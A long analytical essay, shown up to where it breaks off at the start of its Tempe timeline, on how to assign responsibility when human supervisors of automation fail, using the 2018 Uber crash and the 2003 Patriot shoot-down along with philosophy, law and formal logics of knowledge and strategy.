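# Who could have prevented it: reconstructing responsibility in supervisory-control accidents, from the 2018 Uber crash to the Patriot shoot-downs

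## Supervising automation, and what it takes to be responsible when it fails

People now supervise machines that drive cars, fly aircraft and classify targets for missiles. When one of these machines kills someone, investigators, courts and the public ask what the supervisor should have done. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its operator had been looking away from the road until about a second before impact. In Kuwait, on the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army crew fired a Patriot missile at what their radar showed as an incoming Iraqi missile, and killed the two airmen aboard a returning British Tornado.

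It seems that a person could have prevented each accident, the Uber operator by looking up and the Patriot crew by holding fire. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Yet the two cases seem different, and explaining why requires terms from engineering, philosophy and law.

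### What the supervisor does

In supervisory control, automation performs a task while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. That person is the operator, whether a safety driver, a missile crew member or an airline pilot with the autopilot on. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with a boss who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results.

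In supervisory control, strictly defined, the computer closes the control loop. It reads its surroundings through its own sensors, acts on them, reads the result and acts again. The operator sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information. The simplest example in the 1984 account is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse doors that were closing automatically.

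Sheridan and Hennessy give the supervisor five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. Sheridan's *Automation* lists six, placing diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Accidents mostly depend on how the supervisor monitors, diagnoses, and intervenes. Monitoring means watching automation that is usually working properly and making small corrections. Diagnosing means working out what has gone wrong, and intervening means stopping what the machine is doing or taking over by hand. An operator can fail at any one of these while doing the others well. According to the NTSB, the failure in Tempe was in monitoring. The Patriot crew were watching their display but got the diagnosis wrong.

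Sheridan and Hennessy thought it plain that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, semiautonomous system, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full access to the information. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the operator will see. Their ideal system supplies only the information a decision needs, in the form easiest to understand. It also alerts the operator to conditions that may need attention, and suggests what to do or at least lays out the likely results of the options. Few systems come close. What an operator knew at a given moment depends partly on the designer, which matters a great deal when assigning blame.

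Trust complicates monitoring further, because an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Sheridan and Hennessy worried about operators who trust too little and waste time checking, though they also cited an experiment in which novices handed a task to a computer despite ready evidence that they did it better and faster themselves. The two opening cases point to too much trust. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely when it usually works. According to the Ministry of Defence, the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

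### Control, knowledge and culpable ignorance

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and an adequate grasp of what she was doing (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this pair of conditions through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart back to Aristotle.

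In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he had all the control that responsibility requires but still seems blameless, because he did not know what he was doing. Philosophers have proposed four things he might have to be aware of: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him. They disagree about the last. Neil Levy holds that blame is appropriate only if the agent believed she had alternatives, while Carolina Sartorio argues that someone can be blameworthy even if she knew she could not have done otherwise.

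Most writers think true belief is enough to meet the second condition, so "knowledge" is slightly too strong a word for it. Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. The man correctly believes the powder is arsenic, but he doesn't know it, because he has no good reason for his belief. Nobody would think this excuses him.

Ignorance, then, usually excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* treats the question of what makes ignorance culpable as central to the theory of responsibility. The traditional answer traces the blame to an earlier act or omission that left the person without a true belief she later needed. Holly Smith called this a "benighting act". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a pilot who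 begins her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. She is blameworthy for the take-off if she is blameworthy for not knowing about the lock. Her responsibility is derivative because it depends on something she did or failed to do earlier. An operator who looks away from the road fits this pattern closely, since looking away causes the ignorance that matters a few seconds later.

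Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy argue that tracing must continue back to an act the person consciously believed was wrong while doing it. If ignorance is culpable only because of an earlier benighting act, and that act was itself done in ignorance of its wrongness, then its culpability depends on a still earlier act, and so on. Conscious wrongdoing of this kind is rare, or at least very hard to establish, so on their view most everyday blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unwarranted.

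Most philosophers think the argument must contain a mistake. The reply most relevant to operators comes from capacitarians, who say that a person can be to blame for not noticing something if she *should and could* have noticed it, given the evidence in front of her, her opportunity to take it in and her mental capacities. In George Sher's example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets the dog. She bears the dog no ill will and made no earlier choice that looks wrong, yet many people still blame her.

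Capacitarians also distinguish a duty to find something out from a standard of being aware of it. An operator's job includes both. Looking at the road is an activity that a supervisor can order, train for and check. Noticing the pedestrian is a state of mind, and critics object that becoming aware happens to a person and is outside her direct control. This objection has some force against blaming an operator who looked and did not see, but much less against blaming one who did not look. Even then, blame depends largely on whether she could have kept paying attention after a long stretch of faultless automation, which is a question about human attention as well as character.

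### The senses of "responsible"

Arguments about accidents also go wrong because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. Hart told a story to separate these meanings, about a sea captain who drank every night of his last voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. Karin Boxer quotes it in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

| Sense | What it means | In the captain's case |
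|---|---|---|
| Role | The duties that come with a position | As captain he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew |
| Causal | Being a cause of the outcome | His drunkenness was responsible for the loss of the ship; he always said it was the winter storms |
| Legal | Liability to a legal sanction or to pay | A court found him criminally responsible for his negligent conduct |
| Moral | Being open to moral blame | He is morally responsible for the deaths |

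Hart also identified capacity-responsibility, which concerns whether the captain was sane enough to answer for his actions. It seldom comes up in accidents with trained operators, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out of its version of the scheme.

People often blend these senses in ordinary speech. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines a party guest who knocks over a vase. When the host comes in and asks who is responsible, she wants to know whose fault it was and perhaps who will pay, as well as who caused it to fall. A person who neglects a role may become responsible for the results in all the other senses, but this does not follow automatically. A person can even be legally liable without having caused anything, as when the law holds them vicariously liable for what someone else did.

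In Porter and colleagues' scheme, being causally responsible for an accident means being *a* cause of it, not necessarily the main one. By that definition, the Tempe operator's inattention was a cause of the crash, as were the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Uber's decision to switch off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Porter and colleagues also hold that a role must be one its holder can perform, and they give the instantaneous human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of an unrealistic demand. An operator who is assigned such a role anyway may become what *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) calls a "liability sink", absorbing blame for outputs she did not create and may not understand.

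### What each inquiry is for

Official reports on the same accident can look contradictory when they only address different questions. Under section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB determines one or more probable causes and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. Its investigations are "not conducted for the purpose of determining the rights, liabilities, or blame" of anyone. Federal law also bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident.

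Still, the NTSB's statement of probable cause in Tempe reads like an accusation. The board attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency afterward, as contributing factors. A reader could easily mistake that order for a ranking of guilt, which the board disclaims.

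The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013) similarly describes military inquiries as a way to understand what happened and what changes would stop it happening again. But these inquiries also examine conduct against orders. In the Tornado case, the Royal Air Force board reported that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence, but it listed those rules among the contributory factors. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

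The published summary contains no finding of negligence against anyone. Military inquiries have sometimes led to such findings. After a Chinook helicopter crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in 1994, senior RAF officers reviewing the inquiry found the two dead pilots grossly negligent. The British government set that finding aside in 2011.

A criminal court asks something narrower than either kind of board. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observed that punishment for serious crimes depends on certain mental conditions, and that these are easiest to state in the negative, as excuses. One of his examples is a mistake about the nature of the thing a person's action affects, which is a fair description of a crew who take an aircraft for a missile. The prosecution has to prove whatever mental state the statute names. American definitions often follow the Model Penal Code, a template that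 the American Law Institute published in 1962, and Arizona's are close to it:

- **Knowledge**, where the crime concerns a result: the person is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- **Recklessness:** she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it.
- **Negligence:** she is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

For the last two, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a reasonable person would have behaved. Civil negligence requires only a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same job.

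Suppose an operator watches a video while her car drives itself. If she sees a pedestrian and lets the car continue, certain it will hit him, she acts with knowledge. If she realises that she may well fail to notice somebody and watches anyway, she is reckless. If she never thinks of the danger, she is at most negligent. Her behaviour would look much the same to an observer in the last two cases, but the difference could decide what crime she has committed.

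Punishing negligence troubles some theorists because the negligent person had no guilty thought. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* presents Hart's answer, which is that she had the mental capacities to do what the law required and did not use them. This is close to the capacitarian position on blame, and both depend mostly on what it means to say that she "could" have complied.

### Four questions to put to a case

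Since the inquiries answer different questions, comparing them requires a set of questions that belongs to none of them. Four will serve, where an agent is any person or organisation that played a part:

1. What did the agent know?
2. What could the agent have found out?
3. Was there a course of action, choosable on that information, that would have prevented the harm?
4. Who else had one?

The first question comes from the knowledge condition and the second from the problem of culpable ignorance. The third is the control condition with an important restriction added. Holding fire was within the Patriot crew's power and would probably have saved the Tornado and its crew. But the symbol on their radar stood for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar sets, and if it had been accurate, holding fire could have killed them. They had no way to tell from the display that holding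 fire was the right choice. The second question covers whether they could have learned more in the minute or so available.

The Tempe operator, by contrast, should have been watching the road whether or not anybody was crossing, and she did not need to know that a pedestrian was there to do so. This is the main reason the two cases seem different, even to someone who thinks Uber was more to blame than she was.

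The fourth question keeps the inquiry from stopping at the person nearest the controls. The Tornado's crew, for example, had procedures for a failure of their IFF (identification friend or foe, the radio challenge and reply by which friendly aircraft identify themselves), but could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The board concluded that they did not know, and that some power failures might not show in the cockpit. The officer who reviewed its findings recommended changing the installation so that every kind of failure would trigger the warning.

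## Turning an accident timeline into a formal model

Logicians and computer scientists can precisely describe situations like the Patriot crew's, in which a person has the right option but cannot recognise it. They list the courses of events that the evidence allows, mark the ones the person could not tell apart, and ask whether any single plan would have worked in all of those. Software can answer that question once the model exists. But someone has to build the model from an investigation's timeline of events, displays, warnings and actions, and the timeline leaves several modelling choices open.

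### A pump with an unreliable alarm

An invented case that can be worked through by hand shows where those choices come in. A nurse operates an automatic pump that gives a patient a drug to keep his blood pressure up. An alarm indicates that the pump is delivering too much, but this alarm is sometimes false. If it is true, the patient will die unless she stops the pump. If it is false, stopping the pump will kill him. She could measure the flow by hand, which would take about half the time she has. Instead she leaves the pump running. The alarm was true, and the patient dies.

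The steps below turn this timeline into an epistemic-temporal model, a model of the possible courses of events and of what each agent can tell apart at each moment. They combine standard elements of the literature on knowledge and strategy and do not follow any single published method.

1. Choose the agents and the start time. Everyone and everything left out belongs to the environment. Here the nurse is the only agent, and the model starts when the alarm sounds.
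2. Divide time into steps, short enough that nobody could have learned something and acted on it within a single step. The pump needs three. The nurse chooses at time 0 and again at time 1, and by time 2 the patient has survived or died.
3. List what each agent could do at each step, including looking and asking. These are easy to forget, because they change what a person knows and leave the machine as it was. At time 0 the nurse can stop the pump, leave it running, or measure the flow while it runs. At time 1 she can stop it or leave it running. Once she stops it, it stays off.
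4. List what each agent observed at each step, meaning what reached her and not what some screen displayed. The nurse hears the alarm at time 0. At time 1 she has a flow reading if she measured, and otherwise nothing new.
5. Add the alternative histories that the evidence leaves open. A history is one possible course of events up to a given moment, and the timeline supplies the actual one. The pump has two hidden states, overdose and normal flow. Combined with the nurse's choices, they give ten complete histories.
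6. Link the indistinguishable histories, in which an agent has received the same information and so cannot tell which is actual. At time 0 the nurse cannot tell overdose from normal flow. At time 1 she still cannot if she simply left the pump running, but a measurement breaks the link.
7. Mark the histories that contain the harm. The patient dies in five of the ten.
8. Write the questions as formulas and check them. Accident histories end, so a temporal logic for finite sequences suits them. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) uses one whose basic statements include do(*i*, *a*), meaning that agent *i* performs action *a*. Its operators "next" and "until" are enough to define others, such as "never".

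Alternative histories need care, because the nurse's uncertainty is different from the investigators'. She could not tell a true alarm from a false one, so the model links those histories for her. But if investigators cannot establish whether the ward was too noisy for her to hear the alarm, linking the two versions would wrongly imply that she was unsure whether she had heard it. It is safer to build one model for each version and compare the verdicts. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) offers another method, in which statements can take extra truth values, such as "unknown" or "inconsistent", where evidence is missing or conflicting. The paper shows that the computation needed for checking grows only linearly with the number of values.

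### Knowledge, strategy and informed ability

The usual definition of knowledge comes from interpreted systems, which Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, build on. At each moment every agent has a local state, which holds the information available to it, and the environment has a state of its own. A run gives all these states from moment to moment. An agent cannot distinguish two moments, whether in one run or in two, if its local state is the same at both. Write *h* ∼ᵢ *h*′ when agent *i* cannot tell history *h* from history *h*′, and K*ᵢ*φ for "*i* knows that φ". Then:

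> K*ᵢ*φ holds at *h* if and only if φ holds at every *h*′ with *h* ∼ᵢ *h*′.

At time 0 the nurse knows that the alarm is sounding, because it sounds in both histories, but she does not know whether the pump is delivering an overdose, because it does so in only one of them.

How much she remembers also matters. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) treats two histories as indistinguishable only if they are equally long and the agent could not have told them apart at any step. Under this assumption, called perfect recall, an agent never forgets a difference she has seen.

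A formal model must also specify what the operator knows about how others behave. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, point out that researchers have used two different definitions of knowledge, often without saying so. They differ on whether an agent knows the strategy another is following and can therefore rule out any history that conflicts with it. Automation follows a program, so an accident modeler has to decide whether the operator knew that program. A nurse who has read the pump's manual may be able to rule out histories that a newcomer cannot.

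Distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members pooled their information. Formally, a group can tell two histories apart if at least one of its members can. Suppose a technician replaced the alarm's sensor that morning and knows that the sensor is now reliable, but is in another building and can't hear the alarm. The nurse hears the alarm but doesn't know about the sensor. Neither knows that the patient is getting an overdose, but they have distributed knowledge of it. With a telephone call, one of them could learn of the overdose and act on it.

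A strategy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. It is uniform if it prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. "Stop the pump if the alarm is true, otherwise leave it running" would always save the patient, but at time 0 it is not uniform and the nurse cannot follow it. Informed ability is then:

> At *h*, agent *i* has informed ability to avoid the harm if and only if *i* has one uniform strategy such that the harm never occurs while *i* follows it from any *h*′ with *h* ∼ᵢ *h*′.

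This can be written as ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩ G ¬harm in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for statements about what agents can bring about. G means "now and always", and ¬ means "not". Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, take the double brackets to mean that the agent can identify and execute a strategy. They call this subjective ability because the strategy has to work from every state the agent considers possible, whereas objective ability requires it to work only from the actual state. They prefer subjective ability for games such as bridge, where a good plan has to win whatever cards the opponents might hold.

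The nurse has seven uniform plans at time 0. Four of them show what is at stake:

| Plan | Alarm true | Alarm false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Lives | Dies |
| Leave running, then stop | Lives | Dies |
| Leave running throughout | Dies | Lives |
| Measure, then stop only if the flow is too high | Lives | Lives |

In the other three plans, the nurse measures the flow and then ignores the reading or does the opposite of what it indicates, and each plan leads to the patient's death in at least one column. So the nurse has informed ability at time 0, but only because she can measure the flow.

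By time 1, having left the pump running, she no longer has a uniform strategy for saving the patient. Stopping the pump would in fact save him, and she knows that one of her two options will, but neither option works in both histories. The definition requires one plan that works in all the histories, so having some plan for each is not enough. Time 1 is still the last effective moment, the latest time at which her action could prevent the harm. An observer who knows the outcome will naturally focus on that moment, even though she could have saved him then only by luck.

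*Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) describes a case with the same structure. A self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches a junction where it should give way to a car. The car's driver can avoid a collision by either slowing down or speeding up, depending on the truck's speed, which she cannot judge. She slows down and they collide, though speeding up would have saved her. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to hold her responsible. They then replace her with a self-driving car that receives the truck's exact speed by radio. This car has the same options she had, but it is to blame if it slows down.

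### Definitions of responsibility

Researchers who define responsibility formally disagree about how much knowledge it requires. At one extreme, it requires none. A but-for cause is an event without which the harm would not have happened, so leaving the pump running was a but-for cause of the death, whatever the nurse knew.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* treats causal responsibility as a matter of degree. Like the published causal models of the Uber crash, it uses structural equations, which describe how each variable depends on the others. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five of his supporters would have to switch to make it 6–5, and then any one of the remaining six could change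 the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility for the victory is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If he had won 6–5, each of his supporters would have had a degree of responsibility of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016), this measure matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) also reviews a refinement that considers how normal an event is, since people are more willing to call unusual events causes.

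Their degree of blame is the agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

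In the pump example, suppose the nurse thinks at time 1 that there is a 30% chance the alarm is true. Leaving the pump running makes her degree of responsibility for the death 1 if the alarm is true and 0 if it is false, so her degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If she had stopped the pump, her degree of blame would have been 0.7. She made the better choice by her own estimate, but no choice available at that point would have reduced her blame to zero.

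The answer also depends on which beliefs supply the probabilities. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what he believed, his degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. Relative to what he would have believed had he read the literature and tested the patient, it is high. A lawyer could make the same argument about the flow reading the nurse never took, which would raise her degree of blame from 0.3 to 1. Chockler and Halpern leave it to the court to decide which beliefs count. Their definitions also deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so Chockler and Halpern don't claim to settle moral blame.

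Naumov and Tao define blame as all-or-nothing. A group is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group knew how to prevent it. The group knew how if a single combination of its members' actions would have prevented the outcome from every starting situation they could not tell from the real one, even by pooling their information. Their companion paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2019), leaves knowledge out and requires only that a preventing strategy existed. Adding knowledge has the attractive consequence, which they adopt as an axiom, that anyone to blame for an outcome knew beforehand that she would be to blame if it happened.

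The definition is harder to accept for groups. Under it, the nurse and the technician are jointly to blame at time 1 because together they had the information to save the patient, even though neither had any reason to call the other. Any larger group that includes them both is also to blame, even if the added member is a passer-by.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) deals with the passer-by. It defines a group as responsible if, at some earlier point in the actual history, the group had a uniform strategy to avoid the outcome and no smaller group within it did. In the paper's example, a king's wine passes four rivals. North and East carry 1 and 3 grams of poison, and West and South, who reach the cup later, carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 grams of either is fatal. All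 four add what they carry, and the king dies from the remaining 4 grams of antidote.

None of the four alone could have guaranteed the king's survival. Four minimal groups could: South with any one of the others, or the other three together. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide the responsibility using the Shapley value from game theory. If the four join a group one at a time, each person's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival first gives the group the power to save the king. South's share is 6/12, and each of the others gets 2/12.

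Their informal account requires that the group could have prevented the outcome given what it knew. The formal definition is weaker and tests only objective ability, because it requires a uniform strategy but covers only the outcomes that follow from the actual state. At time 1, "stop the pump" is a uniform strategy that happens to work from the actual state, so the nurse counts as responsible for failing to make a lucky guess.

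Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, avoid this. In their sense, a group has strategic responsibility if it had informed ability and no smaller group did. Informed ability here means that, at some point in the actual play, the group had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome from every state it could not rule out. They also define causal responsibility, which holds everyone else's strategy fixed and ignores what the group knew, and they prove that it matches but-for causation exactly. In the firing squad, the marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility, while each of the ten has a tenth of the strategic responsibility, because only the whole squad could have ensured that the prisoner lived.

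Another tradition, stit logic (for "seeing to it that"), starts from what an agent does rather than what she could have prevented. An agent sees to an outcome if her choice guarantees it whatever others do. Jan Broersen's logic of mental states adds knowledge to this to distinguish the grades of guilty mind in criminal law. Roughly, an agent *knowingly* does something if she knows that her choice guarantees it. The nurse did not knowingly kill the patient, since for all she knew the alarm was false. She would have done so knowingly if she had measured the flow, found it too high and left the pump running. Naumov and Tao (2023) proved in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* that having been able to prevent something can be defined in terms of seeing to it, but not the other way round.

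*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) applies both traditions to finite sequences of events. An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if her strategy guaranteed it and it was avoidable. She is *passively* responsible if another strategy would have avoided it, given what the environment was going to do. A new, intermediate notion, *inexcusable* passive responsibility, also requires that the other strategy was at least as good as hers against everything the environment might have done, so she cannot plead that she did not know what was coming. This is close to the ordinary idea of having no excuse, and it has an advantage over informed ability because the alternative need not have been certain to work.

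The table applies these definitions to the nurse who leaves the pump running. The verdicts are worked examples, not published results. Naumov and Tao's games have a single move, so her whole plan is treated as one action when applying their definition.

| Definition | Model starts at time 1 | Model starts at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Yes | Yes |
| Chockler and Halpern: degree of blame, if she thinks the alarm 30% likely to be true | 0.3 | 0.3 |
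| Yazdanpanah and colleagues | Responsible | Responsible |
| De Giacomo and colleagues: passive | Responsible | Responsible |
| De Giacomo and colleagues: inexcusable | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Naumov and Tao | Not to blame | To blame |
| Baier and colleagues: strategic | Not responsible | Responsible |

All of these verdicts assume that the facts are known, which is seldom true after an accident. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) acknowledges that attributing passive responsibility requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy, a very strong demand when some of the agents are human. When only the record of events is available, De Giacomo and colleagues attribute responsibility if at least one behaviour of the environment that fits the record would justify it, which favours the accuser. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume an all-knowing judge, but suggest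 two alternatives for future work: a credulous judge, who holds a group responsible if it is responsible in at least one possible history, and a cautious judge, who requires it to be responsible in all of them. A criminal court should presumably be cautious, while a safety board looking for things to fix has good reason to be credulous.

### What software can compute

A model checker is a program that checks whether a formula holds in a model. This problem is easy for ATL with perfect information. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski give a running time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Imperfect information makes the problem much harder. When agents also have perfect recall, it is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model.

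The common workaround is to consider only memoryless strategies, which depend on the current state and not on how the agent got there. The problem then becomes decidable, though it is still at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking their notion of responsibility is exactly as hard. The model checker MCMAS takes this approach. The drawback is that agents forget anything the current state doesn't record. If the pump's state at time 1 recorded only whether the pump was on, a memoryless nurse who had measured the flow would no longer have the reading and could not carry out her one good plan. Modellers can fix this by writing the memory into the states, with separate ones for "on, measured, too high" and "on, not measured". Belardinelli and colleagues regard this extra encoding as a drawback and look instead for restricted systems in which perfect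 recall stays decidable. In their systems, anything an outsider tells one member of a group also reaches every other member. Maubert and Murano obtain a similar result for hierarchical cases, in which agents' information can be ranked from coarser to finer.

Undecidability arises for systems that may run forever, so it matters less for accidents, whose timelines end. A finite timeline unfolds into a finite tree of histories, on which a program could in principle try every plan. Baier and colleagues show that on such a tree, with perfect recall, deciding whether a given group is responsible takes only polynomial time. But the tree itself can be enormous. One operator with three options a second for one minute has 3⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 4 × 10²⁸, even without hidden states. A usable model will therefore divide the timeline into a handful of decision points instead of representing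 it as a continuous recording.

When the exact formula is hard to check, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski approximate it with two formulas that are easier to check. The first, which is fast to check, tests whether an agent who could see everything could have avoided the harm. If not, the real agent couldn't have either. If the second formula is true, the real agent certainly could have avoided the harm. If the first is true and the second is false, the question remains open. *STV* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) presents an experimental tool that implements several such algorithms and can also construct the strategy, which would give an inquiry something concrete to test in a simulator.

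Investigators can sometimes analyse the machine's part in an accident without an abstract model. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid that answers counterfactual questions from a program's own code. In its simulated crash, a self-driving car without right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a turn, but the other car goes straight on. The investigator first asks whether a different signal could have made the self-driving car wait. She then asks whether it would have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. A reasonable design gives the answers yes and no, a reckless one no and no, and one built to cause crashes no and yes. Investigators cannot query a human operator this way, so they have to use evidence to establish what she knew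 and what she could have done. The serious objections concern this step.

### Three objections

The nurse had the informed ability to prevent the death if the model starts at time 0, but not if it starts at time 1. An earlier start would also include the manager who bought a pump with an unreliable alarm. If the model starts early enough, almost anyone could have prevented the death. Even the nurse could have done so, for example by calling in sick. Choosing the start time is the formal counterpart of the philosophers' problem of how far back to trace culpable ignorance.

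An analyst can check every step and report the whole period during which each person had informed ability, rather than choose one start for the timeline. For the nurse, that period is only time 0. Starting earlier then adds agents and moments but keeps the abilities already found, unless it also introduces new histories that the agent could not rule out. The analyst also has to account for roles. Calling in sick would have saved this patient, but the nurse had no duty to do it and no reason to think of it. The logic does not record either fact, so the analyst has to start each person's period when their duties began, and state that choice.

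The list of actions matters just as much. Without "measure the flow" on it, the nurse never had informed ability. Structural models have the same weakness. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the variables record only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2. If they also record whose rock hit, it is 1. It falls back to 1/2 if the modeller rules out the case in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses.

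Still, evidence can show what an operator could have done. Manuals, training records and timed trials would show whether the nurse had the equipment, knew how to use it, and could have finished in time. If adding or removing one action changes the verdict, investigators know which fact to examine most closely. The objection is fatal only to an analysis that hides its list of actions. For other analyses, it is a reason to publish the list with the verdict and to run the model with and without that action.

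The most serious objection is that these models treat people as perfect reasoners. Baier and colleagues assume that players are aware of the game, the other players, their own actions and the outcome, and they consider only players with perfect recall. A nurse in such a model sees at once that measuring is the only safe plan, which a real nurse could miss when faced with a loud alarm, a dying patient and perhaps a dozen earlier false alarms that week. Knowledge in these models is also never mistaken, so modelling a person misled by a warning requires a different approach, such as the logic of error that researchers have applied to the pilots of Air France 447.

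Assuming a perfect reasoner weakens a finding that the nurse had informed ability much more than a finding that she lacked it. If a perfect reasoner with her information had no plan that was sure to work, neither did she, however tired or alert she was. A finding that she had informed ability shows only that such a plan existed. Whether a competent nurse would have found it is a matter for experiments and expert witnesses. The analyst can also build a weaker agent into the model by adding reaction times or merging observations that people tend to miss.

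Weakening an agent's memory in the model takes more caution. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes an agent who knows that a certain choice will bring about the outcome she wants, even though it will confuse her first. A definition that tests her know-how separately at each step misses that she can achieve this outcome, because what she can achieve depends on what she knows when she chooses.

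A finding that the nurse had no ability to prevent the death depends on which histories the analyst includes. Informed ability requires a plan that works in *every* history the agent cannot rule out, so a single far-fetched history can eliminate it. Suppose the flow meter might also be faulty, once in a million readings. The nurse's plan to measure now fails in one history, so she had no informed ability at any time. A defence lawyer could excuse almost anyone this way. De Giacomo and colleagues' test is less fragile, because measuring could still count as the better plan without being infallible, but it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. The natural remedy is to add probability, which Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) do in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*. They combine it with time, knowledge and strategic power in one logic, and show that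 the logic has an efficient model-checking procedure. An analyst could then ask whether the nurse had a plan that she knew would make the death much less likely, which is closer to what a court means by reasonable care. Someone would still have to estimate how likely a false alarm was, and in most accidents that number is as disputed as anything else.

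## Tempe: what the operator could see and do in the last six seconds

The Tempe crash suits this kind of analysis because the car recorded so much. Its computer logged the speed, each object the sensors detected and each manoeuvre the software planned, while a cabin camera filmed the operator. The NTSB used these records to build a timeline with steps as short as a tenth of a second. Whether the operator could have prevented the crash depends on how quickly she would have braked if she had been watching the road, which the timeline cannot show. It also depends on braking calculations in which the NTSB appears to have made a mistake.

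### From first detection to impact

At 9:58 p.m. the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Elaine Herzberg was walking across the road from the median, on the car's left, pushing a bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car and had completed the same test route more than 70 times.

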